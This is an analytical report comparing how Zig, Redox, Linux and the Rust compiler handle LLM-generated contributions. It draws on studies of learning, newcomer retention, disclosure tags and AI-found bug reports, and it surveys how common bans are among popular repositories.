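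InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026) summarises Kelley's related argument that automated submissions lower code quality and weaken social ties within a project.

Suppose a maintainer spends four hours helping a newcomer with a change that the maintainer could have written in two, so the project loses two hours. If a newcomer who becomes a regular later saves the project 100 hours, helping is worthwhile on average when the chance of that is above 2%. At 10%, the expected gain is eight hours. If relying on a model halves the chance to 5%, the expected gain is still three hours, so a project with time to spare should help the LLM user too. A project with a long queue should help somebody else first. Cro's argument therefore depends heavily on the queue. It can hold even if LLM users are worth helping, as long as the expected gain is higher for the people they would displace.

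Cro says that critics who call the ban unenforceable have missed the point. The reasoning seems to be that maintainers judge a person over many exchanges, so someone who can't explain their own code will eventually be found out. A contributor who secretly uses an LLM but understands everything they submit may never be caught, but also does the least harm to Zig's plan to develop contributors.

### Whether newcomers stay

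Most newcomers don't become regulars, with or without AI. *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) followed 4,002 newcomers to 330 projects who each made at least three commits (saved changes to the code). Of those who joined on their own, 9.6% eventually became part of the core, defined as the smallest group responsible for 80% of a project's commits. Earlier research found that about half of contributors contribute only once, so someone sending a first patch probably has a 5% chance or less of joining the core. Even that chance can justify helping newcomers if a regular is worth as much as in the example.

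Maintainers also need to see what a newcomer has misunderstood. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on five years of emails among open-source mentors. One mentor wrote that a patch used to show where its author was confused and which design decisions had been hard, but that LLMs now obscure this. This is a good objection to generated patches even when they work, because a reviewer can't correct a misunderstanding that doesn't show in the code.

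### What people learn when a model writes the code

The best evidence that AI use can reduce learning is a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises with Trio, and half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

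The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the scores were normally distributed, a random member of the group without AI would outscore a random member of the AI group about 70% of the time. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

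How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Two generated the code and then questioned the assistant until they understood it, and they had the highest average, 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions. But the results don't fit a rule that anyone who generates code learns nothing.

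*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well people understand code they have just produced. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an LLM chat, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then put four errors into each participant's own programs and five into a prepared version of the third, and asked the participants to find them.

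| Code | Errors found | Estimated time per error |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the LLM | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

People understood their LLM-assisted code less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's. They took longer to find errors in the LLM-assisted code than in their own, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Using the LLM had saved them about ten minutes, far more than the extra time they spent looking for errors. Participants who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task did worse.

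Other studies that Oertel and colleagues review had mixed results. One, with 21 participants, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. In another, 54 students built websites, and those who used a coding agent remembered and understood their own code substantially less well than those who used a chatbot. The second study is more relevant in 2026, because an agent can write, test and correct a patch without its user seeing an error message.

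None of this research studied volunteers on an operating system. The exercises took minutes, and the tests came soon afterwards. Someone writing a Redox driver may spend weeks on it, get detailed review comments and have to fix it again a month later, which gives them many more chances to learn what the model did. Volunteers may also care more about learning than paid participants told to finish quickly. Seven of the people Oertel and colleagues interviewed said they avoided LLMs for hobby projects or when learning something new. But kernel code is harder to understand than a grade calculator, and a newcomer who skips the early difficulties may find the later ones impossible.

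Shen and Tamkin also had trouble enforcing their own ban on AI. In a pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in a second pilot with stricter warnings. These were paid online workers, who had less reason than a would-be Zig contributor to care about the rules.

### Whether AI users come back

A person who learns less from one patch isn't necessarily less likely to send another. The available repository studies don't test Cro's bet directly, which would require following newcomers who used AI and similar ones who didn't, and comparing how many were still contributing a year later.

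Afroz and colleagues examined over 1.2 million pull requests at 294 projects. In 2025, one-time contributors sent 5.8% more pull requests than expected from the earlier trend, and projects merged an 18.2% smaller share of them than expected. The timing fits the spread of coding agents, but the researchers couldn't see who used AI. Someone who sent a first pull request in December 2025 would count as a one-time contributor even if they returned in January.

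Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests*, studied tasks that 30 popular projects had set aside for beginners. Projects merged 61.9% of newcomers' attempts in the year to June 2023 and 42.2% in the year to June 2025. The researchers suggest that AI-generated submissions may have made maintainers less willing to offer such tasks, but call their evidence anecdotal. The merge rate for new features stayed at about 54%, which would be surprising if AI were making all kinds of newcomers' work worse. Even if AI users did return less often, the cause might be how projects received them, since rejection can drive people away.

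Some evidence points the other way. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) found that the number of returning contributors at vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, kept growing after coding agents arrived. This shows that a project can build up a group of regulars while agents are in wide use, but not that AI helped keep them, since both programs were in great demand. In a survey reported in *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 80% of respondents agreed that AI support made them more comfortable making a first contribution. A ban probably turns away some of these people before a maintainer meets them, including a few who would have stayed.

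A project could instead test whether newcomers understand their patches, whoever wrote them. In a survey by Afroz and colleagues, 67% of 229 open-source practitioners said they were likely to adopt such a requirement. The test would keep the two high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial and exclude people who copy carelessly from a website. But Cro's contributors were already passing reviewers' questions to a model, so the test would probably need a live conversation, which a team with a review backlog can't offer to everybody.

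### Changes kept out of Zig

The best-known change that the ban kept out came from Bun, a program written in Zig that runs JavaScript outside a browser. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. According to Willison, Bun's developers maintain a fork of Zig (a separately developed copy) and modified it to compile Bun four times as fast. They said that, because of the ban, they had no plans to offer the work to Zig.

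A Zig core contributor replied in the forum thread *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times* that Zig wouldn't have wanted the fork's changes anyway, and that "AI is entirely besides the point". One of these changes makes the compiler analyse several parts of a program at once. Zig's developers plan to do this too, but they have been changing the language first so that the order of analysis can't affect the result. Bun's fork lacked those language changes, so by the contributor's account the same program could compile on one run and fail on the next.

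The other change split up the work that Zig passes to LLVM, an outside compiler library. Zig's developers had put their effort into replacing LLVM instead, which cut the time to build Zig's own compiler from about two minutes to 31 seconds. With another new feature, rebuilding it after a small edit took less than 0.4 seconds. The contributor was defending the team's plans, but these objections would apply equally to a handwritten patch. Bun's speedup is therefore weak evidence that the ban has kept useful code out of Zig.

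The ban on finding bugs with LLMs could do more harm. Someone in the same thread suggested that Bun's team pick out the changes that helped most, work out why, and file a ticket for each. The commenter also wanted Zig to accept reports of bugs found by a model once a person had confirmed them. Redox's wording allows such a report, but Zig's current rule excludes it even if a person reproduced the bug and wrote every word.

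Coding agents have also made private forks easier to maintain, since an agent can reapply a company's patches to each new release and repair whatever no longer compiles. The ban is therefore less restrictive for users, who can have a change that the project refuses. But the project may be worse off, because people with useful changes have less reason to negotiate with its maintainers. Bun's fork also shows that although an agent can make old patches fit new code, somebody still has to notice that the two designs have diverged, and every user of the fork depends on that person.

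Redox users could avoid some of this trouble because drivers run as separate programs. Someone could publish a generated driver without maintaining a copy of the whole system, though they would have to update it often while Redox's interfaces keep changing.

A strict ban can appeal even to people who don't oppose AI. Mitchell Hashimoto, who wrote the terminal program Ghostty in Zig, uses AI heavily and doesn't fully agree with the foundation's approach. Yet in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, Hashimoto (2026) promised the foundation $400,000 over two years and praised how it attracts and develops talented people. This is one donor's opinion, so it can't show that contributor poker works.

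### Contributors who need help with language

Zig lets people post in their native language, and readers can use whatever translation tools they like. This has an advantage over letting authors translate with an LLM because the original stays available, so a developer who doubts a translated sentence can check it or ask somebody who speaks the language. The Brazilian user with a crashing USB device would be much better off under this policy than having to guess whether Redox would accept a translated report.

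The reader now has to translate, however, and a busy maintainer may put off a report in Portuguese. A long code review in two languages would also tire both people. Many contributors would prefer to write in English and have a model correct it, which Zig forbids.

The rule is harder on some disabled people. A programmer with dyslexia can use an ordinary spellchecker but not an LLM that makes their sentences clearer, and posting in another language doesn't help them. Someone who dictates because typing is painful may not know whether their software uses an LLM to clean up the transcript. Zig's rule has no exception for either. Zig forbids discussion of the code of conduct in the project's spaces, so contributors can't raise the problem there, but they can write to Kelley or Cro privately.

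Redox could adopt Zig's language policy without weakening its own ban. An exception for accessibility would require more trust, because a maintainer can't easily tell a description that an LLM tidied up from one it generated. But if the aim is to find people who understand their code, fluent prose is a poor test.

### Redox's summer students

Redox's developers haven't given contributor development as a reason for their ban. But they mentor students through a summer programme, which is the kind of investment Cro describes and takes more hours than an ordinary review.

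Mentoring programmes can find lasting contributors. In Ouf and Guizani's study, 14.0% of contributors who joined through them, mainly through Google Summer of Code, reached the core of their project, compared with 10.6% of those who joined through short events such as Hacktoberfest. Mentoring programmes choose their applicants, so the whole difference can't be credited to the mentoring. Half of the mentored contributors left within about six months, perhaps because they lost the support that had kept them going.

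If a student has a model do the summer's work, Redox might get a finished feature but nobody who can maintain it. The mentor may also lose interest. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who said several Python groups were taking a year off because of burnout. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* reports that unverified AI contributions at hackathons have moved maintainers' time from mentoring to reviewing.

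A mentor is much better placed than an ordinary reviewer to prevent this. They can ask the student to explain a design before coding it and to fix a small bug without AI during a weekly call. Redox's rule also allows what seven people did in Shen and Tamkin's trial, which was to ask a model about concepts and write the code themselves. It bans generating a driver and then studying it closely, even if the student comes to understand it well.

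Zig's argument for turning LLM users away is weaker at Redox if Redox has fewer newcomers to choose from. A summer programme with more good applicants than mentors is closer to Zig's situation, because a student who lets a model do the work takes a place that another student could have used to learn.

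## Linux and Rust: AI-generated code allowed under conditions

Linux and the Rust compiler both accept some code written by language models, while Zig and Redox accept none. Linux lets contributors choose their own tools and holds them responsible for the result. The Rust compiler's developers allow generated code only in narrow circumstances and require contributors to disclose it. Both policies matter to Redox because Linux's is the best-known alternative to a ban among operating systems, and Redox's developers can't build their system without the Rust compiler.

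### A person answers for every Linux patch

The Linux rule came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly one-day meeting of about 30 invited kernel developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin pushed for a documented consensus at the meeting. The participants agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but made no commitment to enforce it. The text shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

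The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires whoever submits a patch to review all the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, and take full responsibility for it. The submitter must also add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin. An AI agent must not add that line, because only a human can legally make this certification.

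The rule doesn't limit how much of a patch a model may write. A contributor could have an agent write a whole driver, then read it, sign it and submit it. The maintainer of that part of the kernel could still reject it, as with any other patch.

Contributors must also make sure that their code is compatible with the kernel's licence, version 2 of the GPL. Accidental copying from existing kernel code is therefore less risky for Linux than for Redox. If a model writing a new Linux driver reproduces a function from an old one, their licences are normally compatible, and the kernel can keep the function with the proper notices. The same function in a Redox driver would conflict with Redox's MIT licence. Code copied from a closed-source program would be a problem for both projects.

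### The label that few people used

The February 2026 version of the Linux kernel documentation also required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI agent and model version, to help track AI's changing role in development. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming the model gave proprietary software companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. The change also removed most of what the Software Freedom Conservancy had asked projects to record a month earlier.

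The shorter label did not work well either. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test release, had the tag. Kernel developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it, so a maintainer could learn very little from a missing tag.

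Nobody knows how many of the untagged commits involved a model, so the 10% figure is not a compliance rate. If half of all commits involved a model, the tag was on 20% of the commits that needed it. If only a fifth did, it was on 50%. Either way, many people left out a label that carried no automatic penalty. Redox can expect even fewer labels because it closes labelled work at once.

In October Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions and had previously supported the tag, backed its removal. Maintainers reached the same conclusion at that year's Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post strongly opposed to the kernel's direction, quotes LWN's report of the meeting. Maintainers still wanted to know how a patch had been made, but they agreed that this information didn't need to be in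 the permanent record of changes. They suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches.

A reviewer who reads the cover letter gets the information when it is most useful, but anyone who later wants a list of generated patches, perhaps because a model turns out to have copied something, would have to search old emails. LPAR predicts that this will make it hard to tell whether LLMs caused a future defect.

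The same post argues that unlabelled code will make the GPL unenforceable in the United States, because people who register a copyright there have to identify the AI-generated parts. That goes too far, because most of the kernel is older than coding models, and a company that took the kernel without following its licence would be taking that human-written code too. The argument is stronger for a new driver that a company could use separately.

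According to Linuxiac, the kernel developer Laurent Pinchart disagreed with dropping the tag, arguing that the project still needed clear expectations about AI even if some contributors ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, replied that the project would not make "stupid rules" against particular tools. He suggested sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers and write assembly code to prove they understood their programs.

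The comparison is a weak reply to Pinchart. Programmers rarely have to check a compiler's output because it follows from their source code in a well-defined way, whereas a model can produce plausible code that doesn't do what was requested. A disclosure rule also doesn't stop anyone from using a tool. Torvalds made a stronger point when he said that AI use is a poor measure of competence. By early November, the kernel's documentation no longer included the tag.

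### The load on Linux's reviewers

Maintainers still have to read patches even when contributors are responsible for them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* reported that AI bug hunters were searching the kernel's 40 million lines of code and that maintainers called themselves "completely overwhelmed". The 2,000 figure counts CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of security flaws. A new kernel comes out every nine or ten weeks, so that is about 30 a day. Somebody has to process each one, though most are probably not serious, because kernel developers assign a CVE to almost any fix that might affect security.

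Linux has responded partly by using more AI. A bot called Sashiko now reviews patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists. Posch reported that Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, announced a budget in August for reviewing patches with Meta's models. Kicinski said they were running several leading models on each patch to catch invented findings.

In *Citation Needed*, a talk proposed for a kernel conference in October, Tabba (2026) explained that Sashiko finds real bugs, but in difficult parts of the kernel it also makes up details of how a processor works and confidently reports bugs based on them. A maintainer then has to spend time disproving the report. Tabba, who works at Google, considers a false report like this worse than a missed bug. That may be true of trivial bugs but probably not of serious security holes.

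In passages that LPAR quotes, Torvalds also told the Summit that it was time to make contributing harder for new people and to stop spending years teaching them. He described ending each LLM session with a cleanup that takes a couple of hours, more than a free account allows. Asked whether this would shut out bright newcomers, he answered that kernel development was only for serious developers, and that being serious included having enough resources.

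This is nearly the opposite of Zig's policy, though both projects have more would-be contributors than they can handle. Zig refuses LLM users so it can spend its time on other newcomers, while Torvalds would spend less time on newcomers in general. That probably works for Linux because many companies pay people to work on it. Redox has no such supply of paid developers, and a rule favouring people with expensive AI subscriptions could exclude some of the students it mentors.

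The situation seemed to be improving by November. The second test release of Linux 7.4 contained many AI-assisted fixes, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reported that Torvalds saw them as encouraging progress. Maintainers usually have less to do when a bug report comes with a fix. In BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small user-supplied programs, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

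Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reported that Torvalds also thought the worst of the flood of patches might be over. It is too early to tell from one test release, particularly an unusually large one that included code he had been too busy to add to the previous release.

### Rust's compromise

Rust's developers had no single leader who could settle the question. On 5 August 2026, Jynn Nelson announced in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) that five teams had adopted rules for the repository that holds the compiler, the standard library and some related tools. Nelson, who wrote the original version of the rules, stressed that they were not an official position on LLMs and did not cover the whole Rust project.

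Nelson gave three reasons for it, all similar to those given by projects with bans. The first was that a polished contribution no longer proved that its author had put in effort or understood the code. Rust's reviewers had been reluctant to close pull requests that represented someone's hard work, and had treated them as a sign that the author wanted to join the community and be mentored. Neither habit made sense if a model had done the work, and with autonomous agents there might be nobody to mentor.

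The second was a shortage of reviewers, which LLMs had made worse. The repository had 1,281 open pull requests when Nelson wrote. If each took 40 minutes, as in the illustrative month at COSMIC, one person would need 854 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to read them all once. As at COSMIC, much of reviewing is deciding whether a change is a good idea at all, according to Nelson.

The third was that some contributors, like some of Zig's, answered reviewers by pasting in a model's replies. "If we wanted an LLM's opinion, we could have asked it ourselves," Nelson wrote. Others listed a standard Git command as proof that they had verified their work, though the command mainly checks for stray spaces and leftover conflict markers.

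Moderators were already handling these cases under unpublished rules. Newcomers could have a pull request closed without knowing why, so Nelson considered even an unpopular written policy an improvement.

The Rust project's *LLM Usage Policy* lets people use models to answer questions, check and suggest, but "not to create." Anything that only the user sees is allowed without disclosure. A contributor may ask a model to explain the compiler or privately review a draft. They may also have it generate several solutions, then learn from those and write a new one from scratch.

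People may not post comments, issues or pull request descriptions that a model originally wrote, unless they clearly mark the generated text as a quotation and make their point in their own words. They also may not use a model to write documentation or the compiler's error messages. Teams may not let an AI review replace a human one.

Several other uses are allowed if the contributor discloses them. These include machine translation, trivial changes that could hardly be written differently, and finding bugs, as long as a person verifies each bug. Larger generated changes are allowed only as an experiment, under five conditions:

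- A reviewer has agreed in advance to review the generated change.
- It is very unlikely to weaken Rust's soundness, the guarantee that ordinary Rust code can't corrupt memory.
- The code is at least as good as the project expects from a person.
- Tests cover every unusual case that the author or reviewer can think of.
- The author and the reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully.

The first condition addresses the unplanned changes that Soller complained about at COSMIC, because a Rust reviewer can decline a change before there is any code to review. The testing condition is stricter than it is for human-written code, because models have made tests easier to write. If the part of the code being changed has no test suite, the contributor must create one or close the pull request.

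Members of the Rust organisation are exempt from the soundness condition, but the policy strongly discourages them from using the exemption. The rustc-dev-guide, the compiler developers' handbook, suggests that reviewers refuse other contributors' generated code in any part of the compiler "where wrong code does not look wrong". This is a sensible way to divide the work, because careful reading offers little protection against errors a reviewer can't see.

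The experiment also limits the share of LLM-created pull requests. If more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week period are LLM-created, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days and until the share falls below half. But the count can include only requests that people disclose or moderators identify. If Rust's contributors disclosed as rarely as Linux's seem to, the true share could pass half long before the limit took effect.

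### The disagreement over Rust's policy

Nelson had proposed the policy on 17 April, under the account name jyn514, in the pull request *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust* (2026). Adoption took more than three months, and Nelson later complained about "nightmare" approval requirements involving 30 people.

Many Rust developers found AI valuable, while others thought its effects on society and the climate ruled out any use. To keep the proposal moving, its organisers barred commenters from discussing the environment, long-term social or economic effects, the copyright status of a model's output, or the morals of people who use LLMs. DeVault (2026) published this list in a blog post, *Add an LLM policy for rust-lang/rust*.

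The restriction probably helped, because a discussion of whether LLMs are good for the world was unlikely to produce agreement on pull requests. But the restriction also excluded the main reason NetBSD and QEMU gave for their bans. The finished policy therefore covers reviewing and learning much better than it covers where generated code came from.

Some people thought the result was too strict. In the forum thread *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy*, a contributor with over 100 pull requests to the repository sympathised with overworked reviewers but objected to a "presumption of inferiority" about LLM-assisted work. The contributor wanted reviewers to judge each contribution on its merits.

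The objection describes the policy accurately, since Rust openly sets a higher standard for generated code. But like any quality rule, the alternative it proposes takes reviewers' time, because they have to judge merit. An experienced contributor can also avoid most of the difficulty by finding a willing reviewer, which should be easier for someone with 100 accepted changes than for a stranger.

### How Rust's moderators apply the policy

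Rust's developers know they can't enforce many of these rules. They want to remove "plausible deniability", so that a contributor must either follow the policy or knowingly break it. Pinchart made a similar argument for keeping the Linux tag. The two projects drew opposite conclusions from the same weakness, perhaps because they wanted disclosure for different purposes. Linux's tag was supposed to identify generated patches for maintainers, and it failed at that. Rust also uses disclosure to show that someone has been dishonest, which can work even if most violations go unnoticed.

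A pull request form will ask authors whether a model wrote their code. Reviewers don't have to investigate the answer, but if they doubt it, they should report the pull request privately to the moderators and not accuse the author in public. The policy rules out writing style as evidence, on the grounds that people writing in a second language, neurodivergent people and those who over-explain are most likely to be wrongly accused.

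Lying about LLM use leads to a warning first and possibly a ban if it happens again. For other violations, reviewers may tell the author what to fix or close the request, and Nelson asks them to direct the author to a chat channel for mentoring. Redox, by contrast, threatens a ban for the first attempt to get around its rule. Rust's approach is more lenient toward someone who panics and gives a false answer once, but a warning does little to deter someone who wants only one patch merged.

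The Rust repository also contains instructions for coding agents. These *Agent instructions* forbid them to write anything but trivial pull request descriptions and issue texts. A contributor who has never read the policy may therefore learn about it when their agent refuses. Redox could add a similar file with almost no effort. It could help a student who submits a generated patch without knowing about the rule, though it wouldn't stop someone determined to cheat.

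### The same submissions under three rules

Earlier, this report tested Redox's wording on a generated network driver and a handwritten fix for a bug that a model found. The three rules give different results for these cases. The table also includes a bug report written by a model.

| Submission | Linux | Rust compiler repository | Redox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver patch that a model wrote | Allowed if a person reviews and signs it | Comparable code allowed only as part of the experiment | Not allowed |
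| Handwritten fix for a bug that a model found | Allowed | Allowed if the person verifies the bug and discloses the model's role | Allowed |
| Bug report that a model wrote | Allowed, but maintainers may ignore it if nobody has reproduced the bug | Allowed only as a marked quotation alongside the person's own account | Not allowed |

The person submitting the driver to Linux would read it, check the licensing, sign it and probably mention the model in the cover letter. Acceptance would then depend mainly on whether the maintainer wants the driver and thinks it is good enough.

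The Rust repository contains no network drivers, but if Redox adopted Rust's policy, the contributor would need to find a willing reviewer before submitting anything. They would also have to write the driver's documentation by hand, including the comments that explain why each block of "unsafe" code is safe. Writing these comments could be a good test of understanding, because someone who can't explain why a memory access is valid probably shouldn't submit it.

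Testing might be the hardest condition to meet. Somebody would have to imitate the network chip in software or run the tests on a real one, and Rust's policy makes no exception for tests that are hard to write. A newcomer's driver might also fail the soundness condition. Although Redox runs drivers outside the kernel, a driver can make a device write directly into the computer's memory, and a wrong address could damage another program's data. Rust's policy might exclude many of the same drivers as Redox's ban, but a careful contributor could still get one accepted.

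All three projects accept a handwritten fix for a bug that a model found, and Redox's written rule requires the least. Rust asks contributors to disclose the model's role, while Redox's rule doesn't mention it. A contributor might still be wary of telling Redox's maintainers, since the rule doesn't guarantee that they would treat the fix like any other.

Rust's policy also settles the three cases that Redox's wording leaves open. A translated bug report is acceptable with disclosure, preferably next to the original. Autocomplete gets no special treatment, but its output usually counts as a trivial change. A generated patch still counts as generated however much a contributor edits it, though the contributor can study it and then write their own version. Redox could copy these definitions and keep its full ban. The rule would be much longer than 61 words, but honest contributors would have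 less to guess about.

### What Redox gives up by refusing AI-written reports

Redox's ban covers issues, so the maintainers should close a security report labeled as AI-written even if the flaw is real. They may still read it first and fix the flaw themselves, and the reporter can write a new report by hand. But the rule doesn't require anyone to read the report before closing it, and the reporter may not try again.

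How much Redox loses from this depends on how often such reports are right. In a talk in August, Kroah-Hartman estimated that a quarter to a third of the findings from even the best models are false positives (Samuel, 2026, *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*). By that estimate, most of their findings are real. But it comes from one maintainer's experience, and reports from people using cheaper models may well be worse.

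If Redox received 30 reports of that quality and a developer spent an hour checking each, the developer would find between 20 and 23 real bugs, or one about every 80 to 90 minutes. That would be a good use of time for kernel code, where a person can spend days finding one serious flaw. But the estimate assumes that each report is about a different bug and that the developer knows the code well, since Kroah-Hartman warned that separating real bugs from false ones takes a lot of expertise.

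Duplicate reports have been a serious problem for Linux. According to Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel*, Torvalds complained in May that AI-generated reports were overwhelming the kernel's security mailing list with repeated findings. Kroah-Hartman also saw very similar reports arrive at almost the same time, and took this to mean that chatbots pass one user's discovery on to others. A simpler explanation is that people are giving the same models the same code. If half of the real bugs in the example were duplicates, the time spent per bug would double to between 160 and 180 minutes.

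Valid reports can also burden a small team when they come at a bad time. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, withdrew an unusually large number of planned features from version 19 during testing. Peter Eisentraut, a member of its core team, explained in October that LLM-assisted review could leave developers with a list of about 40 defects in one feature. These were real defects that developers would otherwise have discovered over several years. Some of the withdrawn features had serious design flaws, but others had mostly minor problems in unusual situations. Even if each problem needed only a three-line fix, there were too many to deal with before the release.

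Linux makes bug reporters do more of the work because its maintainers were wasting too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. Its documentation tells AI assistants to try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial and to drop it if it turns out not to be real. They must then write and test a fix, because a model that can find a bug can almost always fix it. If an assistant can't complete a step, it must say so in the report. A person must send the report.

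Redox can't use all of this method while it refuses generated patches. It could ask for a way to reproduce each bug, which would remove many false reports, but a person would have to write the fix. Someone who can run a model but can't program an operating system could send Linux a report with a tested fix, but could send Redox only a description in their own words. This makes little difference for a bug that takes ten minutes to fix, but Redox may have only one or two people who could fix a subtle error in the kernel's memory management.

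Refusing a report also doesn't keep the flaw secret. Kernel developers recently decided to handle AI-found bugs through the normal public process, without the embargo that usually gives developers time to prepare a fix in secret. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, explained that AI was finding the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delayed the fix. An attacker could likewise run a model on Redox's public code and find what the rejected reporter found. If the reporter posted a public issue, the details would normally stay visible after it was closed.

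The danger is small for now because few people use Redox for anything important. It will grow if the developers succeed in making the system a secure host for web services, which is the goal of one of their NLnet grants. They could avoid most of this danger by accepting generated security reports that a person has reproduced, as long as the reports include steps a maintainer can test. They could still close all other generated issues.

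Kroah-Hartman compared LLMs to earlier automatic bug-finding tools, which also uncovered many old mistakes when they were new, and expected about 18 busy months. This makes the exception look manageable. Redox has far less code than Linux, so it should have fewer old bugs to find, though its developers are still adding new code and changing its interfaces.

### The compiler and other upstream software

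Redox's rule covers only contributions to Redox, so it can't keep generated code out of the upstream software Redox depends on. The Rust compiler is the clearest example, since its developers now accept some LLM-generated changes. A generated change to the compiler doesn't necessarily end up in Redox, because a compiler mostly translates other people's code. But the Rust standard library shares the compiler's repository and policy, and the compiler builds parts of that library into ordinary Rust programs, including many that run on Redox.

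Rust's policy does not cover packages from crates.io, the public collection of Rust libraries, or code that the repository imports from other projects. Cargo, the tool that downloads those packages and builds Rust programs, has separate maintainers who can set their own rules, as do the Clippy code checker and several other tools. A program may use dozens of libraries with different policies or none, so a Redox developer who wanted to trace all the generated code in it would have to investigate each library.

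The applications that Redox adopted from COSMIC may also contain generated code, because COSMIC accepted it, if disclosed, until its ban. Redox's developers would find it hard to measure how much. Even Linux, which asked for labels, got them on only a tenth of its commits, and most upstream projects have never kept a count.

A contributor could also use this limit deliberately. Suppose a text editor fails to run on Redox and a model writes the fix. The ban applies if the contributor adds the fix to Redox's recipe for the editor. But if they send it to the editor's developers, who accept it, Redox will get the same code in the editor's next version, and the contributor only has to update the recipe by hand. Taken literally, the rule allows this, because the generated code was never submitted to Redox. A strict maintainer might still call it an attempt to bypass the policy.

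Avoiding all AI-generated code would mean freezing the compiler and every imported program at old versions, or replacing them. Redox's developers would then have to find and write their own security fixes, while AI-written fixes are becoming normal in projects such as Linux. For a small team, that would be far more work than reviewing a few generated merge requests.

The limit matters less if Redox's developers mainly wanted to save time or make sure that people understand Redox's own code, since they don't normally review the Rust compiler and don't have to maintain it. It matters more for copyright, because Redox distributes some of this software and might have to remove a program that contained copied code. But removing one imported program would usually be easier than removing a copied function from relibc after other developers had built on it. Users who want an operating system without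 any LLM-generated code, for ethical or other reasons, can't rely on Redox's rule for that.

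## How common full bans are

Most projects with a written policy on AI accept generated code under conditions, as Linux does. Three studies from 2026 found that between 15% and 22% of projects with such a policy forbid or discourage generated code. Most projects have no written policy, and about 2% of all the popular projects that researchers have searched ban generated code.

### What the written policies allow

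The largest of the three studies is *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, which Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli published in September 2026. They started with the 2,000 active GitHub repositories with the most stars, which users give to projects they like. They looked for policies in files devoted to AI rules, in general contribution guides, and in the instruction files that coding agents read. After removing false matches by hand, they had 245 repositories with a policy. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including Zig and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281.

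The researchers divided the policies among themselves and classified them by hand. As a check, two of them independently answered six questions about each of 30 policies and agreed on 162 of the 180 answers, or 90%. The table shows how the 281 policies treat AI in three kinds of contribution.

| Kind of contribution | Permit | Encourage | Forbid | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 214 (76.2%) | 20 (7.1%) | 42 (14.9%) | 5 (1.8%) |
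| Communication | 39 (13.9%) | 2 (0.7%) | 78 (27.8%) | 162 (57.7%) |
| Issues, bugs and security | 44 (15.7%) | 3 (1.1%) | 41 (14.6%) | 193 (68.7%) |

Communication here means comments, discussions and replies to reviewers. Since 78 policies forbid AI in communication and only 42 forbid it in code, at least 36 projects ban AI-written messages but not AI-written code. The maintainers of DuckDB, a database, may hide or close any comment they believe a model wrote.

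Projects that allow LLM-generated contributions usually set conditions. Of the 281 policies, 189 require a lot of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 137 require disclosure. Redox's certificate also requires contributors to understand their changes, so on this point Redox agrees with most of the permissive projects.

Redox's ban is unusual even among bans because it covers issues and descriptions as well as code. Only 15 of the 281 policies (5.3%) forbid AI in every kind of contribution. Some are stricter than Redox's rule, whose wording covers only what a model generated. The video downloader yt-dlp, for example, forbids contributors from using AI tools at all.

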